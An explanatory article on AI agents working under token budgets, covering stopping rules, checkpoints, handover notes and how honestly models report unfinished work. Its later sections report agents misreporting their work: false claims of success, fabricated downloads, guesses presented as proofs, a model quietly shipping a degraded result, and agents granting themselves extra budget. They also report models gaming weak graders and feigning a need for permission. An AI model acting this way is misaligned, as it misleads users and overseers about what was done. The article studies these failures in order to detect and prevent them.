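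In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they stood by their main finding, because the models began to fail at around 8 disks, where the list of moves needs only a few thousand tokens. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of the 1,023 moves. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help. The researchers also argue that standard solutions are probably in the training data, so writing the short program is weak evidence that a model can follow the steps itself.

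A replication supports them on the Tower of Hanoi. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no response had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks. But on River Crossing, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the researchers gave it only solvable ones.

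A model that can reason may still fail at 8 disks because small random errors build up. If it gets each token right 99.9% of the time, it has only about an 8% chance of writing 2,550 tokens without a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on a variant of the puzzle fit this pattern. Output limits explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but probably not most of those at 8 to 10 disks.

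It is also unclear how many openly shortened answers Apple's researchers marked as failures. They say they filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format, but they don't say how many. Still, all-or-nothing grading gives the same zero to very different responses. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen model had to list the 127 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with 7 disks. It made an illegal move at step 23, made more after it, and announced at step 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg. A model that listed 60 correct moves and said it had stopped there would also have scored zero, although its user could continue from move 61.

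An openly shortened answer shouldn't get full marks either. A model that writes "the pattern continues" hasn't shown that it could continue it, and at 8 disks it had room for the whole list. If graders accepted the phrase as a solution, training would teach models to use it whenever a task was tedious. A fairer grader would check the moves the model gave, confirm that it said where it stopped, and ask it to continue from that position. It could give partial credit for a correct start that is labelled as incomplete, and deduct points if the model falsely claimed to have finished. At 15 disks, where the full list can't fit, the best answer may be a working program with a note saying why the list is missing.

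## When should an agent stop, and what should it hand over?

An agent that runs out of tokens can leave a worse problem than a half-finished list of Tower of Hanoi moves, because it changes files and systems as it works. The unfinished list harms nobody, and the reader can continue from the last correct move. But if an agent has renamed a function in only six of the nine files that use it, a program that ran before no longer does, and whoever takes over has to work out which files are done before continuing.

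*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of work by Anthropic's engineers, describes agents that tried to do too much at once, ran out of context partway through, and left broken code with no documentation. Later agents sometimes saw the existing work and wrongly declared the project finished. To avoid both problems, an agent needs to stop while its code works and it still has enough tokens to explain what it has done.

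### What Codex does when a goal's budget runs out

OpenAI has published the most explicit rule for this situation, as part of the goals feature in its coding agent, Codex. A goal is an objective that Codex keeps working towards over many turns without a new message from the user. For example, a goal might be to cut a checkout page's delay to below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while the existing tests still pass. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) noted the feature's arrival in April, and gihyo.jp (2026) reports that it left experimental status on May 21.

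OpenAI's guide describes four states.

| State | Meaning | Who can set it | Can Codex start new work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The goal is unfinished and within budget | The user or the model | Yes |
| Paused | The user has paused or interrupted the work | The user or the system | No |
| Complete | Evidence shows that Codex has met the objective | The model, if the evidence supports it | No |
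| Budget-limited | The tokens have run out | The system | No, it should only wrap up |

When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any blockers, and identify the next useful step. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* reproduces from the source code the prompt Codex receives at that point, which includes the instruction "do not start new substantive work for this goal".

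OpenAI also says reaching the limit is not the same as completing the objective. If the delay has fallen from 180 milliseconds to 135, the goal isn't complete, however many tokens Codex has used. Codex can mark a goal complete only after checking it against evidence such as files, test results or benchmark output. Another prompt in the source code says this check "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work", and tells Codex not to redefine success as a smaller or easier task. That instruction matters most near the limit, when lowering the target is the easiest way to finish.

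The source code has two more states, which *Codex Source Dive (II)* also lists. "Usage-limited" covers limits on the whole system. "Blocked" means that Codex can't get past an obstacle, and Codex may set this state only after the same obstacle has stopped it for three turns in a row. This rule keeps Codex from giving up too easily, but three attempts could use most of a small budget. An agent that has enough budget left for only one more attempt would do better to describe the obstacle in its summary.

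Codex's software adds up the tokens after each tool call, so a goal usually runs slightly over budget before the software alerts the agent. Suppose the budget is 200,000 tokens, the last tool call brings the total to 203,000, and the summary takes 1,500. The job ends about 2% over budget, which is reasonable for a clear account of the work. OpenAI's guide shows how OpenAI wants Codex to behave, but it is weaker evidence of Codex's actual behavior because it gives no figures for how often Codex follows these instructions.

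A newer budget in Codex leaves less room for a summary. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August test version in which a main agent and all the helpers it starts share one token budget. Each output token counts in full, while each new input token counts as a tenth of a token by default. The software can remind the agents how many tokens are left at set points, such as 65,536 tokens and each halving down to 512. When the budget runs out, each agent finishes its current response and stops.

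Vaughan says this lets an agent finish its thought and write any pending files. That seems optimistic, because an agent may need several responses to change nine files. Agents also get no separate turn for wrapping up, so each has to write its summary before the balance reaches zero. If the summary takes 2,000 tokens, the reminder at 4,096 is the last useful one. Because the helpers use the same allowance, the balance can fall from 16,000 to zero between two of the main agent's requests.

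### Do agents stop when the work is done?

An agent is less likely to run out of tokens if it stops once it has solved the problem. Two studies from November 2026 measured how often coding agents keep working past that point. In both, researchers saved the agent's patch (its changes to the program) at many points during each run and later tested the saved patches with the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw.

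In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested five models on software problems from versions of SWE-bench. The termination lag is *S* − *F*, where *F* is the step at which the first correct patch appears and *S* is the step at which the run ends. Its share of the run is (*S* − *F*)/*S*. The table gives medians.

| Model and test set | First correct patch | Steps after it | Share of the run |
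|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python problems | Step 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine other languages | Step 34 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python problems | Step 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine other languages | Step 50 | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Python problems | Step 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python problems | Step 9 | 6 | 36% |

A perfect stopping rule would therefore have saved a third to more than half of the steps in a typical successful run. It might have saved an even larger share of the tokens, because the agent has more history to read at later steps. In Laguna's runs on the Python problems, the context grew by 78% between the first correct patch and the end.

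But the extra work wasn't necessarily wasteful. The agents spent 48% to 63% of these steps on checks, such as running tests, and most of the rest looking through the code. They couldn't see the official tests, so they didn't know the patch was right. The measure also treats every check made after the patch is correct as extra work, since nothing can improve a patch that already passes. When a check helps an agent replace a wrong patch with a right one, those steps count as work before the solution.

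More work sometimes made the result worse. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version. Laguna broke a correct patch in 39% of its runs on the other nine languages and repaired it before submitting in 31%. A token limit makes this more dangerous, because a run that ends between the break and the repair leaves the user with broken code. The agent can guard against this with little effort by saving a copy of every version that passes its own tests.

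In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for a stopping rule that uses only information available to the agent. They collected about 6,000 runs by eight open models, mostly in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. In that harness, one model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs. In at least 80% of these runs, the model submitted the same patch it had when the tests first passed.

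Stopping at the first passing test saved 24% to 31% of the total cost on new tasks, but it lowered the share of problems solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. A more cautious rule stops the agent when its tests pass twice with no change to the patch in between. In 386 further runs, this rule saved 23% and lowered the share of problems solved by one point. Yang and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to two points, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a larger loss.

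At $2 a job, the rule would save $46 per 100 jobs and lose one success on average, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than $46. If the true loss is two successes, the break-even value falls to $23 per success.

The same rule can also do much more harm in one harness than in another. Yang and colleagues break down the change in the share of solved problems as

−*r* × *u* × *δ*,

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops and *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch afterwards. *δ* is the net benefit of those changes: the share that would have fixed a wrong patch minus the share that would have broken a right one.

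With Qwen3.6-27B, the cautious rule lowered the share of solved problems by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness. Later changes were about equally useful in both, with *δ* at 0.07 and 0.08, but the model would have changed its patch in 40% of the stopped runs in SWE-agent, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was negative, so stopping early raised the share of solved problems by 0.9 points. A developer can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary logs, but needs problems with known answers to measure *δ*.

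Telling the agent to stop sooner had little effect. An instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4%. When the researchers prompted the model at its first passing test to choose whether to submit, it chose to submit in 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although the patch was already correct in most of the cases where it continued. Fine-tuning the model on its own runs, cut off at the second passing test, worked better. This reduced cost by 30% and lowered the solve rate by 1.2 points, averaged over six training runs.

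The researchers used open models and turned off thinking where they could, so the savings may differ for leading models. Passing tests are also weak evidence that a patch is correct, since in about 30% of the runs where they triggered a stopping rule, the patch failed the hidden tests. An agent should therefore treat two passes as a good time to save its work and consider stopping, but not as proof that the work is correct.

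The agent also has to recognise when it won't succeed. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a perfect rule that could stop a run at any command would save 75% of the cost, and almost half of that saving would come from abandoning runs that never reach a correct patch. The experiments on predicting token use found that agents tend to realise they won't succeed only near the end of a run.

### What should be left if the run stops early?

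*RepoClean* (2026) tests how well agents remove obsolete code from a project. The benchmark saves the agent's changes however the run ended, even if the agent reached the 60-minute limit or filled its context window. It then runs the project's tests and measures how much of the obsolete code the agent deleted. An interrupted agent can therefore get some credit for a partial cleanup, but it fails the tests if it left the project broken.

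In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an agent handles 20 requests in a row on the same program, without knowing how many there are or how large its budget is. If it uses up its two hours of tool time or fills its context window, the run ends and scores zero. A zero may be fair for a job that is worthless unless finished, but training on it would give an agent no reason to leave its files in working order when it runs short of time or context.

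*RepoClean*'s method is closer to what a user experiences, because the user inherits whatever is on the disk. An agent should therefore work in steps that each end at a safe stopping point, where the program runs and the agent has saved its changes and a record of them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* calls this a "clean state", meaning that the code has no major bugs and is orderly and documented, so a developer can start on something new without cleaning up first. In the setup it describes, the first agent creates a progress file and a commit, which is a saved version of the code that anyone can return to. Each later agent makes some progress and leaves a structured update.

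OpenAI similarly recommends checkpoints and a short progress log. According to *Follow a goal*, a useful update covers the current checkpoint, what the agent has verified, what remains and whether anything is blocking it.

A simple calculation shows roughly how far apart the checkpoints should be. Suppose an agent has *B* tokens, a checkpoint costs *c* tokens, and the run stops once without warning. If the checkpoints are *n* tokens apart, they cost *Bc*/*n* in total, and the interruption loses *n*/2 tokens of work on average. The sum is smallest when

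*n* = √(2*Bc*).

With a budget of 500,000 tokens and 500 tokens per checkpoint, the ideal interval between checkpoints is about 22,000 tokens. A careful check of one file in the 40-file audit takes 18,000 tokens, so saving the findings after every file is close to ideal. If interruptions are rare, the agent can save less often, although a broken system can harm the user far more than the lost tokens.

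Compaction doesn't replace these records, even though OpenAI has trained models to work through it since *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). A person who opens the project the next day needs a record they can find and read, which a summary written for the model may not be.

Notes in files also help the agent itself. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test from September 2025 on difficult search tasks. Clearing old tool results from the context improved performance by 29%, and letting the agent also keep notes outside the context window brought the gain to 39%. Anthropic has since replaced the model it tested, and the test measured how well the agent finished its own tasks, not how well somebody else could take over.

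### When is a small overrun justified?

Suppose an agent is replacing a database password. It has changed the password in the database but not yet in the application, so customers can't log in. It has 600 tokens left and needs 1,500 to update the application and test a login. Restoring the old password would also take about 1,500. The agent should finish the change, because the extra 900 tokens cost about 2 cents at $25 per million, and stopping would leave the service down until someone noticed.

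The half-renamed function is a different case. With a few short commands, the agent can save its partial work on a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code) and return the main version to its last commit. The program then runs again, and the next agent can still use the six files already changed. Finishing the rename isn't worth going over budget.

An overrun is therefore reasonable if the agent is in the middle of an action, stopping there would do real harm, and finishing would take fewer tokens than any other way to reach a safe state. The overrun also has to be small and have a clear end. If the login test fails after the password change, the agent shouldn't use another 50,000 tokens to investigate. It should restore the old password or, if it can't, tell the user at once that the service is down. In either case, the final message should mention the overrun.

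An enforced token limit can cut an agent off partway through a risky action, so the agent should start one only if it has enough tokens to carry it out, check the result, undo it if necessary and still write its report. Since models often underestimate how many tokens a job will take, it should add a generous margin to its estimate. If it has 30,000 tokens left and a change might take 25,000, it should usually leave the system alone and describe the change for the next person.

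### Asking for more budget

A fixed limit will sometimes be too low for a job that is worth finishing. Gao et al. (2025) report that five leading coding agents took a median of 41 to 58 turns on real software problems, but more than 175 on some complex ones. The agent may have the best evidence that it needs more tokens, but it lacks the information to judge what else the user could do with the money or whether the result is still worth the higher price. If several agents share a token budget, as in Codex, one that takes more than its share may force the others to stop before they have saved their work.

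Agents are also poor judges of when to request more budget. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested GPT-5.4 on software problems with a budget of 50,000 tokens each. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. A live count of the remaining tokens had no visible effect, and agents from several model families never referred to it in over 14,000 messages. When the researchers added a tool for requesting more budget, the agent never used it in more than 5,000 turns.

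The agent then had to choose between extending its own budget and stopping when it reached its limit. It chose the extension 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% when the prompt presented both choices neutrally. The 18-point difference came from wording unrelated to the state of the work. An agent instructed to finish a task also has little reason to refuse itself more budget.

Ramp Labs next gave the decision to a separate model, which saw the task, the tokens used, the changed files and the tests run. Approving earned 1 point if the job would go on to succeed and nothing if it would fail, while refusing always earned half a point. The approver should therefore say yes only if the chance of success is above 50%. On 100 cases, half of which would succeed, six models made the right choice 49% to 67% of the time, so most did little better than a coin toss. (Ramp Labs says that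 four of them approved almost every request, but its own figures imply that each of the six approved between 53% and 59%.)

The approvers were right every time when the researchers told them the true chance of success for each case, so they had trouble judging the evidence, not applying the rule. They were also easy to sway. GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy was 98% when a "colleague" recommended the right decision and 6% when the colleague recommended the wrong one. A separate approver therefore adds little protection if it simply accepts the agent's opinion that success is near.

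A good request gives the approver facts to check instead: what the agent has finished, what the extra tokens would pay for, and what happens if the answer is no. It should also come early. The audit agent knows after its survey that the whole job won't fit, and could write:

> A full audit of the 40 files would take about 770,000 tokens, and I have 500,000. I will start with the 25 files that look riskiest. If you approve another 270,000 tokens, I can check the other 15. Otherwise I will list them as unchecked.

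The agent doesn't have to wait for a reply, because its next step is the same either way. If nobody answers, it keeps to the original budget.

### A handover note for the audit

The partial report in the earlier example tells the user what the agent found and didn't check. A handover note also has to let another person or agent continue without repeating the work. For the same audit, it could read:

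> I was asked to "Audit all 40 files for security flaws. Do not change the application code." I audited 25 files and stopped because my token budget was nearly used up. The session code lets anyone log in without a password, and I recommend fixing this first. In total I found nine serious flaws, which I describe with line numbers in audit/findings.md. The tests in audit/tests reproduce six of them. I found the other three by reading the code and have not confirmed them. All results apply to commit 4f2a91c, so any file that has changed since then should be checked again. The 15 files I did not audit are listed in audit/remaining.md, with the riskiest first. I only skimmed them, so a low place on the list does not mean a file is safe. The export code may let a user download other customers' files, but I noticed this while reading another file and have not tested it. I did not change the application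 code. I added only the audit folder, and no test processes are still running. The next step is to audit the export code, then continue down the list. The remaining files should take about 270,000 tokens, plus 20,000 for the final report.

The note takes about 350 tokens, less than 2% of the agent's reserve for the report. It begins with the status so that a later agent doesn't see nine documented flaws and conclude that the audit is finished. It quotes the request in full because a paraphrase might drop the instruction not to change the code. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5's notes lost details in this way.

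The tests let the next agent confirm six of the flaws itself instead of trusting the note. This is useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. Anthropic's engineers found that agents often praised their work confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre.

The agent should update the findings and the list of remaining files after it checks each file. A sudden stop would then waste at most the 18,000 tokens of work on the current file. Without those records, the same stop could waste nearly the whole budget, because nobody would know which files the agent had checked or what it had found.

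## Do models admit that their work is unfinished?

A handover note helps only if it is accurate, and whoever takes over may have no easy way to check it. Researchers have compared thousands of agents' claims with records of what the agents did, and found that false claims of success are common. But very little of this research involved models short of tokens, so it mostly shows how models report unfinished work in general.

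### Ways to hide unfinished work

A report can hide unfinished work in several ways:

- Silent omission: an agent makes a search service faster but breaks one of its tests, and describes only the improvement.
- Placeholder code: a function that should confirm each payment with the bank returns "paid" for every order.
- A sample presented as the whole: a model reads 200 of 2,000 customer comments and reports what "customers" think.
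- A guess written up as a derivation: a model spots a pattern in four cases, assumes that it continues, and presents the result as proved.
- A claim of checks that never happened: an agent reports that all tests pass when the test program wouldn't start.

These all mislead the user, but they aren't equally dishonest. A lie, in the ordinary sense, is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants someone else to believe. Nobody can read a model's beliefs directly, so it is more practical to check what information the model had in the request, its own trace and its tool results.

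Claims about the model's own actions are the easiest to judge. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a test in which an agent has to fix a billing bug and confirm that all tests pass. The tests can't start because they need a package that doesn't exist. An agent that reports everything as verified has made a false statement, and the error message in its context contradicts it. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, similarly updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't done the work.

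Compaction can change whether a false report counts as dishonest. If a summary wrongly lists the tests as passed and the original messages are gone, an agent that repeats the summary is making an honest mistake.

Presenting a guess as a derivation is close to lying if the trace shows that the model knew the derivation was unsound. *System card*, a forum post by Taucher (2025), quotes an example from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is the safety report published with a model). The model concluded in its trace that a theorem it had to prove could not be true, but its answer gave a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this. GPT-OSS's wrong division in the lottery problem was different, because nothing suggests that the model had noticed the error.

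When a model presents a sample as the whole, its honesty depends largely on what it knew and how it worded the claim. If the search tool returned 200 comments and gave no sign that there were more, the model made an honest mistake. If the model saw the total count and still wrote "I read all the comments", it made an avoidable false statement. If it wrote only "customers complain about delivery", every word may be true, but the reader will assume that the model read the whole file.

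An omission misleads if the reader would naturally assume that the model did the missing work, and would act differently if they knew that it hadn't. For example, an audit report misleads the user if it never mentions 15 files that the model didn't read, but it can leave out two abandoned search methods. Leaving placeholder code is honest if the report mentions it. A "to do" comment on line 400 of a file isn't enough if the report says that the payment system works, since the user may never open it. Inventing the missing work is worse. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes how an agent may fabricate a file and then report that it downloaded it successfully.

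A model's intent is much harder to establish. In *Why do models task game*, the traces before a misleading report often contained no plan to deceive, and a typical one read "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open whether this reflects hidden intent or a habit of writing reports that sound finished. An accountant who signs off on figures without reading them is reckless, even if we can't show that they knew the figures were wrong, and many false completion claims seem reckless in the same way.

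### How common are false reports?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared each claim in 435 work reports, drawn from real conversations between developers and coding agents, with the log of what the agent had done up to that point. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the log or went beyond what the log established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those.

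Yang and colleagues also studied 339 such claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had usually done some real work. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another ran a code checker, kept only the line that listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean", though that line doesn't show whether the checker found errors. Users noticed all of these mistakes, so subtler ones are probably underrepresented.

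In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Of these, 23% involved an inaccurate report from the agent. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems of all kinds became less frequent. But the rise wasn't statistically significant within code-editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Part of it may reflect the growing use of command-line agents, for which inaccurate reports make up a larger share of complaints.

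The share of tasks with a false claim of success can be much higher when only failed tasks are counted. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which software checked the final state of the database. The agent failed in 1,730 of them. It falsely told the customer that it had succeeded in 45% to 48% of the failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of those on telecom tasks. The simulated customer could independently check the result in the telecom tasks, which may have discouraged false claims, but telecom was the only such set of tasks and it differed in other ways too.

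GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, did so in 79%. Advani reports that, in its traces, Qwen tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These percentages measure different things, so it would be wrong to average them or to say that models lie a third of the time. Small changes in definition also affect the rates. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception cut the rate on an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%.

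### What do we know about models that are short of tokens?

There is little evidence on this question. None of the studies above compares the same agent on the same job with a large budget and a small one. Advani also tested agents on tasks involving apps such as email and payments, but left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped partway without recording whether it had succeeded. Those may be the runs most similar to ones in which an agent hits a limit. The public tests of OpenAI's Model Spec don't cover this either, because Guo and Wolfe restricted them to text conversations and left out agents.

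The remaining evidence is mostly single cases. Partway through its list of moves, a small Qwen model announced that it had solved the Tower of Hanoi, and GPT-OSS gave no sign in its answer that it had rushed. *Why do models task game* adds a case in which the model seems to have set its own limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard chart appear in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. After more than 100 steps, it wrote in its trace, "Actually, I've spent too much time on this". It then chose a version that took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the original output, marked it as ready, and described only the speed improvements. The model reasoned its way to this kind of dishonest submission in only 2 of 77 runs, so the case doesn't show that the behavior is common.

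A shortage of tokens also can't be the whole explanation for false reports. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, describes a review of 886 sessions of internal use at Anthropic. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Because the checks were so easy, it probably wasn't skipping them to save tokens.

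A tight token budget could make a model either less or more likely to admit that its work is unfinished. The model has more unfinished work to hide and fewer tokens to describe it. But it also has an excuse for stopping that doesn't reflect badly on its ability, which might make an honest report easier.

Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by giving an agent the 40-file audit with budgets of 800,000, 500,000 and 200,000 tokens, showing it an accurate countdown, and comparing the files it claims to have checked with the files it opened. About 140 runs at each budget would usually be enough to detect a rise in false reports from 20% to 35%.

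### Why would training produce false reports?

In much of training, the grader sees the report but not the work, or doesn't have time to compare them. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that claims success, unless it checks the log and finds that the claim is false, in which case it deducts *k* points. An honest report of partial work gets *h* points. If the grader checks a share *q* of reports, a false claim of success scores on average

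1 − *q*(1 + *k*).

Honesty scores better only if

*q* > (1 − *h*) / (1 + *k*).

Suppose an honest report of partial work earns half a point, while a false claim to have finished earns 1 point if it goes unchecked and loses 1 point if it is checked. The grader then has to check more than 25% of reports for honesty to score higher on average. If it checks only 10%, a false claim averages 0.8 points, so training would favour the false claim. Raising the deduction to 4 points lowers the threshold from 25% to 10%, and giving more credit for honest partial work also lowers it.

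Graders seem to reward confident endings. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. When two agents had both failed, the judges tended to rate the one that claimed success as more likely to have finished. Even with the full task specification, no judge was much better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. Newer models have overtaken the judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but developers may have trained many of today's agents with graders of about that quality.

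Having the grader ignore the report doesn't solve the problem, because a coding agent scored only on hidden tests isn't penalized for claiming checks it never ran. Tang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that rewards of this kind may explain why false reports have grown as a share of complaints while coding errors have shrunk.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that models respond to how they expect to be graded. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to fake success depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points. This suggests that the behavior is more flexible than a fixed habit of ending confidently.

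### Paying models to admit failure

The most obvious remedy is to reward a model for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. OpenAI did this when it trained GPT-5 Thinking (2025), using tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. Some coding tasks lacked something essential, such as network access, and others were too large for the model to finish. In other tasks, the search tool returned errors or a question referred to a missing image.

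OpenAI then measured how often the model gave a deceptive response in similar situations, and compared it with o3, its previous leading reasoning model.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The improvement is large, but the tests closely resemble the training tasks, and the two models differ in many other ways. On AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions from outside researchers, o3 recognised 44% of the cases in which it should decline to answer, and GPT-5 Thinking recognised 53%. So the training probably carried over less well to unfamiliar situations. In a sample representative of ordinary use, an automatic monitor that read the models' traces flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

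Later models have improved further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports about their actions or checks. When the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely to leave this out of its final message. These ratios don't show how often users should expect a false report from GPT-6 Astra.

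### Training a model to confess

One drawback of rewarding admissions in the main answer is that the same score must also reward correct and helpful work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to score honesty separately. The model first answers as usual, then receives a message requesting a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the answer's score.

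In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, which made the letter look compliant, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI researchers compare the method to an anonymous tip line, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A model that has cheated can earn a second reward for reporting it and still keep the first, because the aim is to find out what happened.

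Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 40% of responses, for instance, about one violation in nine would have gone unreported.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that it could learn to fool. The model's answers got worse as it exploited the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because telling the truth was the easiest way to score well on them. This is encouraging because graders will never be perfect.

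A model that confesses can still hide unfinished work from users in its main answer, so they benefit only if the product shows them the confession or acts on it. Most of the violations that models failed to confess came from real confusion, so an agent that never noticed it had skipped a file probably wouldn't confess to it. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. A confession comes after the answer, so the software has to leave enough tokens for it or ask for it in a separate request.

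### Checking the report against the log

A log doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a report and look for evidence in the agent's log. They compared it with the same model given only a short request to find unfaithful claims. Their rates of success on 2,356 claims imply roughly these numbers:

| | FaithDetector | Short request |
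|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of about 480 | 420 | 290 |
| False alarms | 40 | 80 |

The gain came from giving the same model a better procedure. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the model had missed when given only the short request. The researchers developed the procedure from other sessions in the same collection, so it may do less well on other kinds of work.

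Simpler checks can help decide which reports a person should read. Advani trained a simple program to recognise false successes from the words in the conversation. When limited to flagging a tenth of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. About half of its alarms were false, and it needed new examples for each line of business.

If developers used a detector like this as a grader in training, the model might learn to write false reports that the detector can't recognise. A program that relies on wording would be especially easy to fool. FaithDetector would be harder to fool because it compares the report with the log, but it still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping a second check out of training and using it only to test the trained model.

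### Could models disclose too much?

Users dislike caveats, and OpenAI's guidance has warned against excessive ones. But users also dislike discovering that work reported as finished isn't. Yang and colleagues found that sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely about the broken software rather than the false claim.

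A 30-word note about missing work takes about eight seconds to read. Even at the median time for these exchanges, such notes save time overall if more than about one in 40 prevents an exchange.

A more serious worry is that models will learn to label finished work as unfinished. If a grader penalises only false claims, the safest approach is to claim almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing graders with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges too much. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added an explanatory label in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code. An accurate report would list the six finished labels and say that the seventh was missing. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error but leave the user to check six places that were fine.

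A grader should therefore deduct points for false admissions as well as for false claims of success. OpenAI already counts requests for unnecessary confirmation as deceptive behaviour in its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking. An agent that pretends to need permission can end its turn early and leave the user to restart it.

A model that is cut off without warning can't disclose that its work is unfinished. It could start every answer with a warning in case it ran out of room, but nearly all of those warnings would be false.

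### Who should tell the user?

A reasonable principle is that whichever part of the system can detect a gap in the work and reach the user should report it. The model should usually report unfinished checks, but the product should report truncation because its software receives the status code and the model doesn't.

| What happened | Who knows? | Who should tell the user? |
|---|---|---|
| The output cap cut off the answer | The software | The product |
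| The model skipped a check and ended its answer normally | The model | The model |
| The software ended the trace, then let the model answer | The software, and the model if the inserted text explains it | The model if it knows, otherwise the product |
| The harness stopped an agent partway through a job | The harness, with details in the agent's saved notes | The product, using those notes |

The company that runs the model is responsible to developers only for returning a clear status code. The developer is responsible for turning that code into something the user will notice. A company that runs its own chat application is responsible for both. A developer who gives the model a false reason for stopping, such as that the user is in a hurry, can't expect the model to explain the real one.

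The product's notice should state only what the software can detect. "This answer reached its length limit and may be incomplete" is accurate, but a status code probably isn't enough to establish that "the analysis is complete, but the summary was cut off."

The software could get a fuller account by sending the truncated text back to the model and asking what is missing. This would work much like a confession, and a reply of 150 tokens would often be enough. But the software has to include the trace or the log of tool calls. Otherwise the model would have to guess which checks it had finished, and the notice could be another false claim of completion.

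An application can also falsely present a task as complete. The status code "end_turn" means only that the model stopped writing, but the application might show a green tick and the words "Task complete". If the agent's last message lists 15 files as unchecked, the tick contradicts it, and many users will look at the tick first. The label "Agent finished responding" would be less satisfying to read, but it would claim only what the status code indicates.

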